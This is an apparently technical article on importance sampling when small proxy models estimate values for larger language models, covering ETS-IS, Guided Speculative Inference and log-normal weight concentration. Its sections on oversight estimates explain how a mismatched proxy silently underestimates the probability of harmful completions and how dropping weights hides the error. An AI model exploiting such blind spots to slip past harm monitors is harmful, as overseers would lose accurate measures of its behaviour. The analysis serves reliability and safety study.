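# Detecting silent failure when small models estimate values for larger ones

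## Value estimates, proxy models and importance weights

Developers can steer a large language model (the *strong model*) while it writes, without retraining it. At intervals, a program compares several ways of continuing the text, estimates how well the finished text is likely to turn out under each, and favours the promising ones. These estimates need trial endings, called *rollouts*, which the strong model writes slowly and at some expense. Some methods therefore generate the rollouts with a smaller, cheaper *proxy model* and use a statistical technique called importance sampling to correct for the difference between the two models. The correction is exact on average, but in any one batch of samples it can depend almost entirely on a single sample, and this can't be seen from the resulting estimate alone.

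A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and the subscript marks the strong model as the reference. (Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the formulas omit.) Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a text of probability 0.09. Five hundred tokens at 0.5 each make one of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The strong model can use the same product to score a text that another model wrote. Scoring is much faster than writing because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at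 once, so having a proxy model write the texts saves time.

A *reward* $r(x)$ is a number that grades a finished text. It may come from a model of human preferences, a check on whether an answer is correct, or a classifier that flags bad behaviour. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu et al.) points out that a preference reward is available only once the response is complete. A half-written text therefore has no reward of its own, but it does have a *value*, which is the reward to expect if the strong model finishes it. If a correct proof scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, and seven in ten of the strong model's completions of a half-written proof are correct, the half-written proof has a value of 0.7.

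### The reward-tilted target

Asking for the highest possible reward turns out to be a poor goal for steering. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under that goal puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie). This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy, in use for language models since at least 2017, charges the steered model $\pi$ for moving away from the original:

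$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the price of moving. The distribution that maximises $J$ has a closed form, the *reward-tilted target*:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\lambda)$$

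*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the short proof in an appendix. Substituting $p$ into the objective turns it into $J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $p$.

If one text's reward is higher than another's by $\lambda$, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e \approx 2.72$ times larger under the target $p$ than under the strong model. When $\lambda$ is very large, $p$ stays close to the strong model's distribution, and when it is very small, $p$ concentrates probability on the top-scoring texts. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the strong model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Reinforcement learning with this penalty adjusts a model's parameters so that it approximates $p$, while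 steering tries to sample texts from $p$ directly without changing the parameters.

A large $\beta$ can mean strong or weak steering, depending on the paper. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) and the image-generation paper *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) write the tilt as $\exp(\beta r)$, so their $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$. Korbak and colleagues write it as $\exp(r/\beta)$, so their $\beta$ is $\lambda$ itself.

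Drawing from $p$ one piece at a time takes a probability for each next piece. Let $s$ be a partial text. Adding up the target probability of every full text that begins with $s$ gives

$$p(s) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(s)\, V(s)}{Z}, \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\exp(r(x)/\lambda)\big]$$

and dividing the result for "$s$ followed by $a$" by the result for $s$ gives the rule for choosing the next piece $a$:

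$$p(a \mid s) = p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{V(sa)}{V(s)}$$

The strong model supplies the first factor, and $V(s)$ is the same for every candidate. The only missing quantity is $V(sa)$, the expected exponentiated reward over completions. This is the second sense of "value". Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) call it the value function in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Zhao and colleagues call it the optimal twist, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it the energy in *ETS*.

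The exponential has to be inside the expectation. Suppose every completion of one candidate sentence earns a reward of 0.5, while completions of another earn 0 or 1 with equal chance, so both average 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the first candidate has value $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the second $(1 + e^4)/2 \approx 27.8$, so the target favours the second by nearly four to one. The highest-reward completions dominate the average of the exponentials, so an estimator that misses them badly underestimates the value.

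Computing $V$ exactly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{470}$ completions. The obvious substitute is to average the exponentiated rewards of $K$ rollouts from the strong model, but the program must repeat this for every candidate at every decision, so generating the rollouts becomes the bottleneck.

### Importance sampling

Let $q$ be the proxy model, and let $f(x)$ be the score to average, either $r(x)$ or $\exp(r(x)/\lambda)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ changes nothing in the sum, but it changes which model has to write the samples:

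$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}[f(x)] &= \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)\, f(x) \\
&= \sum_x q(x \mid s)\, \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)}{q(x \mid s)}\, f(x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(\cdot \mid s)}[w(x)\, f(x)]
\end{aligned}
$$

The ratio $w(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)/q(x \mid s)$ is the *importance weight*. A text that the strong model is ten times as likely to write as the proxy is gets a weight of 10. The identity holds only if the proxy gives some probability to every text the strong model could write. Setting $f = 1$ shows that the weights average exactly 1 under the proxy. Li and colleagues use this identity to let smaller Qwen3 models write the rollouts for an 8-billion-parameter strong model.

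There are two ways to turn $N$ weighted rollouts into an estimate. The plain estimate divides by the number of samples, and the self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i, \qquad \hat{V}_{\text{self}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i f_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

The plain version is unbiased, so averaging it over many batches gives the right answer, but Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, note that it "may have large fluctuations". The self-normalised version is biased, though the bias fades as $N$ grows. Its result always lies between the lowest and highest score in the batch, and it works even when the weights are known only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, describe a case that needs this cancellation, where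 samples from the original model are weighted to represent the tilted target, whose constant $Z$ nobody can compute.

### Four samples, one of them heavy

Suppose a proxy model writes four rollouts, and a checker scores each one 1 or 0.

| Rollout | Score | Importance weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5% |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 2.1% |
| C | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| D | 0 | 50 | 94.2% |

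The weighted scores add up to 2.0 and the weights to 53.1. The plain estimate is $2.0/4 = 0.50$ and the self-normalised estimate is $2.0/53.1 \approx 0.04$. If D's score changes to 1 and everything else stays the same, the plain estimate rises to 13.0, which is impossible because scores cannot exceed 1, and the self-normalised estimate rises to 0.98. Changing any other score moves the self-normalised estimate by at most about 0.02, so it depends almost entirely on D's score.

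The arithmetic is correct, and the weight of 50 may be too. Suppose texts of D's kind make up 5% of what the strong model would write at this point and 0.1% of what the proxy writes, which gives a weight of $0.05/0.001 = 50$. For simplicity, suppose every other text has the same weight, $0.95/0.999 \approx 0.95$, and that half of those texts score 1 and half score 0. The true value is then 0.475 if texts of D's kind score 0, and 0.525 if they score 1. The true value changes by only 0.05, but the estimate changes from 0.04 to 0.98.

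In the same example, the plain estimate is unbiased only because a few rare batches give estimates that are far too high. Suppose texts of D's kind score 1. Of every 1,000 batches of four, about 996 contain no such text, and their plain estimates average 0.48. The other four or so give estimates near 13. The average over all 1,000 is 0.525, which is correct, but about a tenth of it comes from those few batches. Someone who runs a single batch will almost certainly get one of the 996, whose average is too low.

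### Two measures of mismatch

How badly the weights behave depends on how far the proxy lies from the strong model, and two measures of that distance recur in the literature. In terms of the weights they are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\log w(x)], \qquad \chi^2(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[w(x)^2] - 1$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the weight over texts that the strong model writes. The chi-square divergence is the variance of the weight over texts that the proxy writes. Both are zero when the models agree exactly. Neither is symmetric. For example, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$ averages over the proxy's texts, so texts that the proxy rarely writes barely affect it.

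Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond exponential tilting* that rare, very large weights dominate the chi-square divergence because it squares them, while the KL divergence uses their logarithm, which damps them. The simplified pair of models above has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a chi-square divergence of 2.4. If the proxy were a hundred times less likely to write texts of D's kind, their weight would rise to 5,000. The KL divergence would then rise only to 0.38, but the chi-square divergence would rise to 250. $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ never exceeds $\chi^2 + 1$, and the gap between them has no limit. The paper gives an example with normal distributions in which the chi-square divergence is infinite and the KL divergence is finite.

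Each divergence comes with a rule for how many samples to draw. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that for scores between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most $4(\chi^2 + 1)/N$. For the original pair, with its weight of 50, about 1,360 rollouts guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.1 or less. The effective sample size is roughly the batch size divided by the same $\chi^2 + 1$. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the log weights of the strong model's texts cluster around their average. For the same pair that comes to 1.2 samples, which is plainly too few. The condition fails because 5% of the strong model's texts have a log weight of 3.9 and the rest sit just below zero. So when a few important texts account for most of the mismatch,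 a small KL divergence is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable.

### Values as oversight estimates

A wrong value does more harm when it is an *oversight estimate*, a number that people or automated checks rely on to steer or judge a model's behaviour. If the score is 1 for a harmful completion and 0 otherwise, the value of a prompt is the probability that the strong model answers it harmfully. A proxy that almost never writes the harmful answers will usually produce an estimate near zero. Modest errors can also compound when the estimate is used for steering. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the correct target picks the letters *a* and *b* equally often, but the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, and never off by more than that at any step. A text of 10,000 letters then ends up with about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, nearly five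 times the deviation that chance would typically produce.

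## How a small model's rollouts are used to value a large model's text

In ETS-IS, the proxy model writes only trial endings, which the program grades and then discards. In Guided Speculative Inference, it writes the reasoning steps, most of which stay in the answer. Other methods use proxy rollouts without weights, or with weights that their designers expect to stay near 1. These choices determine how much text each weight has to cover and whether a monitor has any weights to inspect.

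### ETS-IS: proxy rollouts for the strong model's candidates

ETS (Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling), the method of Li and colleagues, splits an answer of up to 512 tokens into four or eight equal blocks and steers once per block. ETS-IS is the version with importance sampling. For each block it takes these steps:

1. The strong model writes $M$ candidate versions of the block.
2. For each candidate, the proxy model writes $K$ rollouts to the end of the answer.
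3. A reward function grades every rollout, and the strong model scores its tokens to supply the top half of the importance weight.
4. For each candidate $s_m$, the program averages the weighted exponentiated rewards:

$$\hat{V}(s_m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{mk}\, \exp(r_{mk}/\lambda)$$

5. The program draws one candidate with probability $\hat{V}(s_m)/\sum_j \hat{V}(s_j)$, appends it to the answer and discards everything else.

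In plain ETS, the strong model also generates the rollouts, so every weight is 1. Step 5 does not need a factor for each candidate's probability because the candidates are already sampled from the strong model.

In the main experiments, the strong model is Qwen3-8B, the proxy is Qwen3-1.7B, $K$ is 3, $M$ is 10 or 15, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The two models split text into the same tokens, so their probabilities for the same text are easy to compare. Rewards are 1 or 0, so a successful rollout contributes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ times its weight, and a failed one contributes its weight. The paper's worked example uses plain ETS on a word problem about renovating a house. Of five candidates for the first block, one had two successful rollouts out of three (a value of 14,685), one had a single success (7,343) and three had none (1 each). The program therefore in effect chose between the first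 two candidates, with odds of two to one.

When rollouts are weighted, a single one can largely decide which candidate is chosen. Suppose there are 15 candidates with three rollouts each, all 45 rollouts succeed, and 44 of them have a weight of 1 while the last has a weight of 50. The weights raise the chance of choosing the candidate with the heavy rollout from 1 in 15 to 52/94, or 55%. Heavy failures have little effect here, because a failed rollout would need a weight of 22,026 to count as much as one success with a weight of 1. Step 5 divides by the total, so the result is always a valid set of probabilities, even if one estimate is far too high.

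The proxy also affects the reward. The correct answer is not available during generation, so Li and colleagues take a majority vote over the rollouts' final answers and cached answers from earlier blocks, then give a reward of 1 to each rollout that agrees with the majority. The importance-sampling identity assumes that a text's reward is the same whichever model writes the samples. In ETS-IS, most of the votes come from the proxy, and the paper describes an unweighted count, so the importance-sampling correction does not apply to the vote. Li and colleagues prove that the vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of samples, provided that the correct answer is the single most likely one. That condition probably fails more often for the proxy, which on its own solved 37.2% of the competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 60.0% for the strong model.

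### What ETS-IS gains and loses

Li and colleagues compare both versions with best-of-N, in which the strong model writes 30 or 50 complete answers and the program picks one with the highest reward. Times are multiples of the time one ordinary answer takes, and $K$ is 3 throughout.

| Benchmark | ETS: candidates, blocks | ETS: accuracy (time) | ETS-IS: candidates, blocks | ETS-IS: accuracy (time) | Best-of-N: accuracy (time) |
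|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 10, 8 | 72.4% (9.85) | 15, 4 | 66.2% (5.88) | 65.2% (6.09) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15, 4 | 94.24% (6.21) | 15, 4 | 91.81% (5.33) | 94.09% (4.89) |
| GPQA (science questions) | 15, 8 | 38.38% (5.71) | 15, 8 | 38.89% (5.50) | 38.89% (5.48) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 20, 8 | 71.34% (4.67) | 10, 8 | 68.90% (2.55) | 67.07% (4.09) |
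| Average, as published | | 69.34% (7.35) | | 66.45% (5.26) | 66.31% (5.16) |

(The published averages don't all match the rows. ETS's four accuracies, for example, average 69.09%.)

On average, ETS-IS is about three points less accurate than ETS and within 0.2 points of best-of-N, which uses almost the same amount of compute. It still beats the strong model's ordinary answers, which average 60.57%. Choosing among the candidates at random would only match that average, so the estimates must carry some information.

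The proxy accounts for only part of the average time saving. It cut the time by only 14% on GSM8K and 4% on GPQA, where both versions ran with the same settings. Most of the average saving comes from MATH500 and HumanEval, where ETS-IS also ran with fewer blocks or fewer candidates. The savings on GSM8K and GPQA are small given that rollouts make up most of the text. By the paper's formula, 15 candidates with three rollouts each and four blocks use as many tokens as 82.5 full-length answers, and rollouts account for 67.5 of those. But the strong model still has to write the candidates and score every rollout.

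GSM8K also gives the cleanest measure of how much accuracy is lost by using the proxy. When Li and colleagues replaced the majority vote with a check against the correct answer, ETS reached 97.57% and ETS-IS 95.00%. Since that comparison doesn't use the vote, the loss of about 2.6 points comes from the proxy's rollouts and their weights.

On AIME24, however, a set of hard competition problems, ETS-IS scored 22.40% and ETS 18.54% with answers of up to 6,144 tokens. ETS-IS was also faster (2.82 against 4.03). The paper's explanation is that the fast proxy leaves time for many more samples. This is evidence that long proxy rollouts can be useful, even though weights generally become more uneven as texts get longer. It is weaker evidence that the weights were reliable, since a vote over more answers could raise accuracy by itself. On HumanEval, raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowered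 ETS-IS's score to 60.37%, slightly below the 61.59% for ordinary answers.

Li and colleagues don't report the measurements needed to answer this question. They don't give the effective sample size, the spread of the weights or the largest weight, and they run no ablation with the weights set to 1 to test whether the correction helps.

### The error bound at three rollouts

Li and colleagues do prove that the estimates converge. If rewards lie between $-D$ and $D$, and no importance weight exceeds $L$, then their Proposition 4 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

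$$\big|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)\big| \le L\, e^{D/\lambda} \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

With $D = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $K = 3$ and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.78 and the right-hand side is about $17{,}270\,L$. The value must lie between 1 and 22,026. Because the weights average 1, $L = 1$ would mean that every weight is 1 and the two models are identical. Even then, the bound allows an error of 78% of the range in either direction. Once $L$ exceeds 1.28, the bound doesn't rule out any possible value. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the range would take 185 rollouts per candidate if the models were identical, and about 460,000 if the largest weight were 50.

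The problem carries over to the paper's guarantee for the finished text. The guarantee bounds the total variation distance between ETS-IS's output and the reward-tilted target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of texts. This distance can never exceed 1, but with three rollouts and four blocks the bound does, so it guarantees nothing even when the small and large models are identical.

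The estimates may still be good, because the bound assumes the worst possible spread of outcomes, and an error that inflates all candidates equally cancels in step 5. But three rollouts are noisy even without a proxy. If half of all completions from a candidate succeed, all three rollouts still fail one time in eight, and the candidate's estimate is then 1 instead of about 11,000. The proposition is correct that a poorly matched proxy needs more rollouts, but it doesn't justify using three, so the case for that setting depends on the benchmark scores.

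### Guided Speculative Inference: proxy drafts that stay in the answer

*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) applies the weights to much shorter pieces of text. Its method, GSI, builds a solution one reasoning step at a time. The proxy writes the steps, and each step ends at a blank line. GSI needs no rollouts because a *process reward model* (a separate model that grades unfinished solutions) gives a reward between 0 and 1 after every step.

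The method rests on a rearrangement of the reward-tilted target. Writing $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$, as the paper does,

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z} = \frac{q(x)\, e^{\beta \tilde{r}(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \tilde{r}(x) = r(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{q(x)}$$

The *tilted reward* $\tilde{r}$ is the ordinary reward $r$ plus $(\log w)/\beta$, where $w$ is the importance weight. It carries the same information as the product that ETS-IS averages, since $e^{\beta\tilde{r}} = w\,e^{\beta r}$.

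For each step of the solution, the proxy writes $n$ drafts. The strong model scores them, the reward model grades them, and the program draws one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\tilde{r}}$. The program keeps that draft if its tilted reward $\tilde{r}$ is at least a threshold $u$. Otherwise, the strong model writes $n$ drafts of its own, and the program draws one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. The experiments use $\beta = 20$ and $u = 0.5$. At that $\beta$, multiplying a weight by ten raises the tilted reward by only 0.115, so mainly extreme weights affect whether a draft meets the threshold.

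Extreme weights can help catch errors. In one MATH500 solution, the proxy rounded 233/43 to 5.5, when the correct value is about 5.42. The reward model gave this step 0.998 out of 1, but its tilted reward was only 0.148. The gap implies that the strong model was about 24 million times less likely than the proxy to write that step. GSI rejected it, and the strong model wrote a correct one. Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding (RSD), an earlier method that applies its threshold to the ordinary reward, kept the mistake and reached a wrong answer. However, GSI's threshold only rejects steps with low tilted rewards. A text that the proxy rarely writes and the strong model often writes has a large weight, which raises its tilted reward and makes acceptance more likely.

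Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of models on five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. In the table, "soft best-of-n" means that one model writes all $n$ drafts and the program draws one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$.

| Method, with $n = 16$ | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B: accuracy | Drafts kept | Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B: accuracy | Drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, proxy only | 57.8% | – | 58.5% | – |
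| RSD | 58.7% | 97.3% | 60.9% | 98.2% |
| GSI | 60.0% | 82.0% | 66.9% | 91.5% |
| Soft best-of-n, strong model only | 62.1% | – | 69.4% | – |

With the Qwen3 pair, GSI closes about three quarters of the gap between the proxy and the strong model, even though the proxy writes more than 90% of the steps. GSI also rejects more drafts than RSD, so the weights alone can't explain the whole difference between the two methods. Removing GSI's rejection step clearly lowered accuracy, but by less as $n$ grew. Geuter and colleagues see this as tentative evidence that a larger batch of proxy drafts covers more of what the strong model would write.

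GSI cut the total time per problem by up to 28% compared with soft best-of-n on the strong model. That advantage can disappear at the larger batch sizes, where the approximation should be best. For the Qwen2.5-Math pair at $n = 256$, GSI took 5.80 seconds per step and 13.0 steps per problem, or about 75 seconds per problem. The strong model alone took 5.88 seconds per step and 11.1 steps, or about 65 seconds.

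### How many drafts the theorem asks for

The distributional guarantee for GSI (the paper's Theorem 1) covers the version without the rejection step. It states that the KL divergence from the reward-tilted target to the method's output, for a single reasoning step, is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\big(\chi^2(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q) + 1\big)\, e^{2\beta r_{\max}} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

With $\beta = 20$ and rewards up to 1, the exponential is $e^{40} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{17}$. If the proxy and the strong model are identical, so that $\chi^2 = 0$, the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 1 only with at least $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ drafts, and a divergence of at most 0.1 only with at least $2.2 \times 10^{18}$. For the largest batch in the experiments, 256 drafts, it guarantees a divergence of at most 34.5. This is a weaker guarantee than no steering gives, because with these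 rewards the strong model's own distribution is never further than 20 from the target.

A second theorem includes the rejection step, under extra assumptions, and bounds the shortfall in expected true reward. The bound contains a factor of $e^{20}$, and at $n = 256$ it allows a shortfall tens of millions of times larger than the highest possible reward.

In an appendix, Geuter and colleagues advise against using the first theorem's bound to choose settings, because it may not be tight. As an example of a practical value, they calculate that about 201 drafts guarantee a divergence of 0.1 when $\chi^2 = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. With the $\beta = 20$ used in their experiments, the same calculation gives $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ drafts.

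The bound is loose because the proof assumes the highest possible reward in one place and the lowest in another. If every draft earned the same reward, the exponentials would cancel, and $\chi^2/(e^{\epsilon}-1)$ drafts would be enough. For a $\chi^2$ of 3.91 and a divergence of 0.1, that is 38 drafts. So depending on how rewards vary between drafts, the proof's method yields a sufficient batch size from 38 to about $10^{19}$. The rewards in a given batch would narrow this range, but the theorem doesn't use them.

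The theorem also assumes coverage, meaning that the ratio $p_{\text{ref}}/q$ has a finite maximum. The paper argues that this is reasonable because sampling at a positive temperature gives every text of limited length some probability. That is true in its experiments, which never cut off the least likely tokens. But a finite maximum can still be very large, and a text with a probability of $10^{-30}$ won't turn up in 256 drafts.

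Unlike Li and colleagues, Geuter and colleagues measure the mismatch between their models. On 50 MATH500 problems, they had the proxy write 64 drafts of each step and used the drafts' weights to estimate the chi-square divergence. The estimates averaged 1.48 for the Qwen2.5-Math pair and 3.91 for the Qwen3 pair, with maximums of 109 and 155. They describe the divergence as "generally well-behaved in practice", which seems fair for typical steps. This favours weighting short pieces of text, since a rollout in ETS-IS can run to several hundred tokens. The description fits the extreme steps less well, since one draft among 64 with a weight of about 101 is enough to produce an estimate of 155.

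Low estimates can also be misleading, because all the drafts come from the proxy. In the earlier example, texts of one kind make up 5% of the strong model's output and 0.1% of the proxy's, and the true chi-square divergence is 2.4. But about 94% of batches of 64 drafts contain no such text, and each of those batches gives an estimate of 0.002.

### Rollouts with little or no correction

Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, use a small model's rollouts to create training data instead of steering. They train a model on pairs of better and worse next steps. They rank the steps by *survival probability*, the chance that a solution continuing from a step ends in the right answer, and estimate it from eight rollouts per step. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters generates the rollouts for the MATH and logic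 problems, even when the model in training has seven or eight billion. For AIME and GPQA problems, where the small model is much weaker, the larger model generates its own rollouts.

The formula for these estimates includes an importance weight and a term from a learned critic. Xiong and colleagues argue that both terms become "mild" when the two models are close, which leaves the correctness of the final answer as the main influence. To keep the models close, they fine-tune the small model on the same data as the larger one. They compare outcomes as evidence but don't report the sizes of the weights. In one test, which used unweighted success counts, an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model were about equally good at predicting whether a partial solution could still succeed. The test treated a partial solution as able to succeed if even one of many completions did,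 so solutions with a 5% and a 95% chance would usually count as the same.

A second test, closer to what the method needs, measures how often the ranking of the chosen pairs agrees with a reference that uses 16 rollouts from the 8-billion-parameter model. Ranking two steps is easier than estimating their values, since a proxy that halves every success rate still ranks them correctly. But the ranking can still be noisy. Xiong and colleagues keep a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimates differ by more than 0.4, a ratio of about 1.5. If the weights and critic terms are all 1, three successes out of eight against two is just enough. For two steps that both have a true success rate of 25%, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 73% of the time.

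Training Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting pairs raised its average accuracy from 42.2% to 66.1%, so the data are useful on average. Training can average out many random errors in the data, but not a consistent difference between the proxy and the strong model, because that difference shifts the labels in the same direction.

The same issue arises when developers use rollouts to train a process reward model. A completing model writes several endings from each step of a solution, and the share of correct endings becomes the step's label. If the reward model will later grade a different model's solutions, the label measures the wrong model's chance of success. A step that only the stronger model could continue to a correct answer gets a low label, and the reward model learns to give such steps low scores. When GSI or a similar method then uses that reward model, its importance weights correct for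 the current drafts but not for the rollouts that produced the labels.

The size of the bias depends on the partial text. In *SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the first eight steps of each solution, and either the same model or a 1.5-billion-parameter one finished it. When a process reward model had graded the opening at 0.5 or more, the small model solved nearly as many problems as the large one. From openings with lower grades, it solved almost none. The *SPECS* method therefore starts with the large model and switches to the small one once a draft earns a high reward. For value estimates, this means that proxy rollouts are most trustworthy where the solution is already going well. Weights can't correct the estimate when every rollout from a weaker opening fails, because if failures score 0, the estimate is 0 whatever the weights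 are.

### What dropping the weights costs

Without weights, the average score of the rollouts converges to the proxy's expected score instead of the strong model's. Because the weights average 1 under the proxy, the difference between the two has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[f] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{q}(w, f)$$

The bias is zero if the weights are uncorrelated with the scores, even if the two models are very different. It is large if the texts that the proxy writes too rarely score very differently from the rest. More rollouts don't reduce the bias. But the variance stays small no matter how poorly the models match. For scores of 0 or 1, it is at most $1/(4K)$.

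For small batches this can be a good trade. In the example with a weight of 50, suppose the rare texts score 1 and half of the others do. The true value is 0.525, and the unweighted average converges to 0.5005. With four rollouts, the unweighted average has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.25, compared with 0.82 for the plain weighted estimate. The weighted estimate becomes more accurate only above roughly 4,000 rollouts. A developer who can run only three or eight has a sound statistical reason to leave the weights out.

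The answer changes if a score of 1 marks a harmful completion and only the rare texts are harmful. The strong model then produces harmful completions 5% of the time, but the unweighted estimate converges to 0.1%. Its mean squared error is still lower than the weighted estimate's up to about 1,000 rollouts, but only because it varies little around the wrong value.

Dropping the weights also removes the evidence that something is wrong. An unweighted average counts every rollout equally, so its effective sample size always equals the number of rollouts, however much the models differ. A program could still compute and record the weights without using them in the estimate, but the strong model would then have to score every rollout, and avoiding that scoring is one benefit of dropping the weights.

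## How the weights concentrate as texts get longer

Keeping the weights has its own cost, which grows with the length of the rollout. The probability of a text is a product with one factor per token, so the importance weight is too, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log w(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Small differences per token compound over a long text. If the strong model gives every token of a 200-token text 5% more probability than the proxy does, the weight is $1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}300$. If it gives every token 5% less, the weight is $0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035$. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this sensitivity the "Curse of the Horizon", a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

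On texts that the strong model writes, the terms $\ell_t$ are positive on average, and their averages sum to exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q)$. On the proxy's own texts they are negative on average, because the proxy tends to pick tokens it rates more highly than the strong model does. In both cases the average of $\log w$ moves away from zero in proportion to $T$, while the spread of $\log w$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, provided the terms don't depend strongly on each other. The weights themselves therefore differ by factors that grow exponentially with that spread. Chatterjee and Diaconis work out a case with $N$ independent components, where the divergence is of order $N$ and the spread of the logarithm is of order $\sqrt{N}$.

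### The log-normal model

A sum of many weakly dependent terms is approximately normal. A simple model therefore treats $\log w$ as normally distributed with variance $s^2$ when the proxy writes the texts. The weights must average exactly 1, which fixes the mean at $-s^2/2$, and the rest follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{texts from the proxy:} \quad & \log w \sim \mathcal{N}(-s^2/2,\; s^2) \\
\text{texts from the strong model:} \quad & \log w \sim \mathcal{N}(+s^2/2,\; s^2) \\
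\text{divergence:} \quad & \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q) = s^2/2 \\
\text{mean squared weight:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = e^{s^2}
\end{aligned}
$$

The effective sample size is roughly the batch size divided by the mean squared weight, so the fraction of samples that effectively count in a very large batch is $e^{-s^2}$.

Suppose the models diverge by 0.05 nats per token (nats are the units when logarithms are natural) and each rollout has 200 tokens. The total divergence is 10 nats, so $s^2 = 20$ and $s \approx 4.5$. The median weight is $e^{-10} \approx 0.000045$, although the mean is 1. Only 1.3% of rollouts have a weight of 1 or more, so a batch of three has about a 4% chance of containing one. In the long run, half of the total weight comes from rollouts with weights above 22,026, and only about one in 258,000 of the rollouts the proxy generates is that heavy. The effective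 fraction is $e^{-20}$, or one sample in 485 million.

The same calculation for other lengths shows how quickly the weights deteriorate:

| Tokens, at 0.05 nats each | Divergence (nats) | Median weight | Chance that three rollouts include a weight of 1 or more | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $e^{s^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 67% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 35% | 12 | 148 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.007 | 16% | 148 | 22,026 |
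| 200 | 10 | 0.000045 | 4% | 22,026 | 485 million |
| 500 | 25 | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.06% | 72 billion | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

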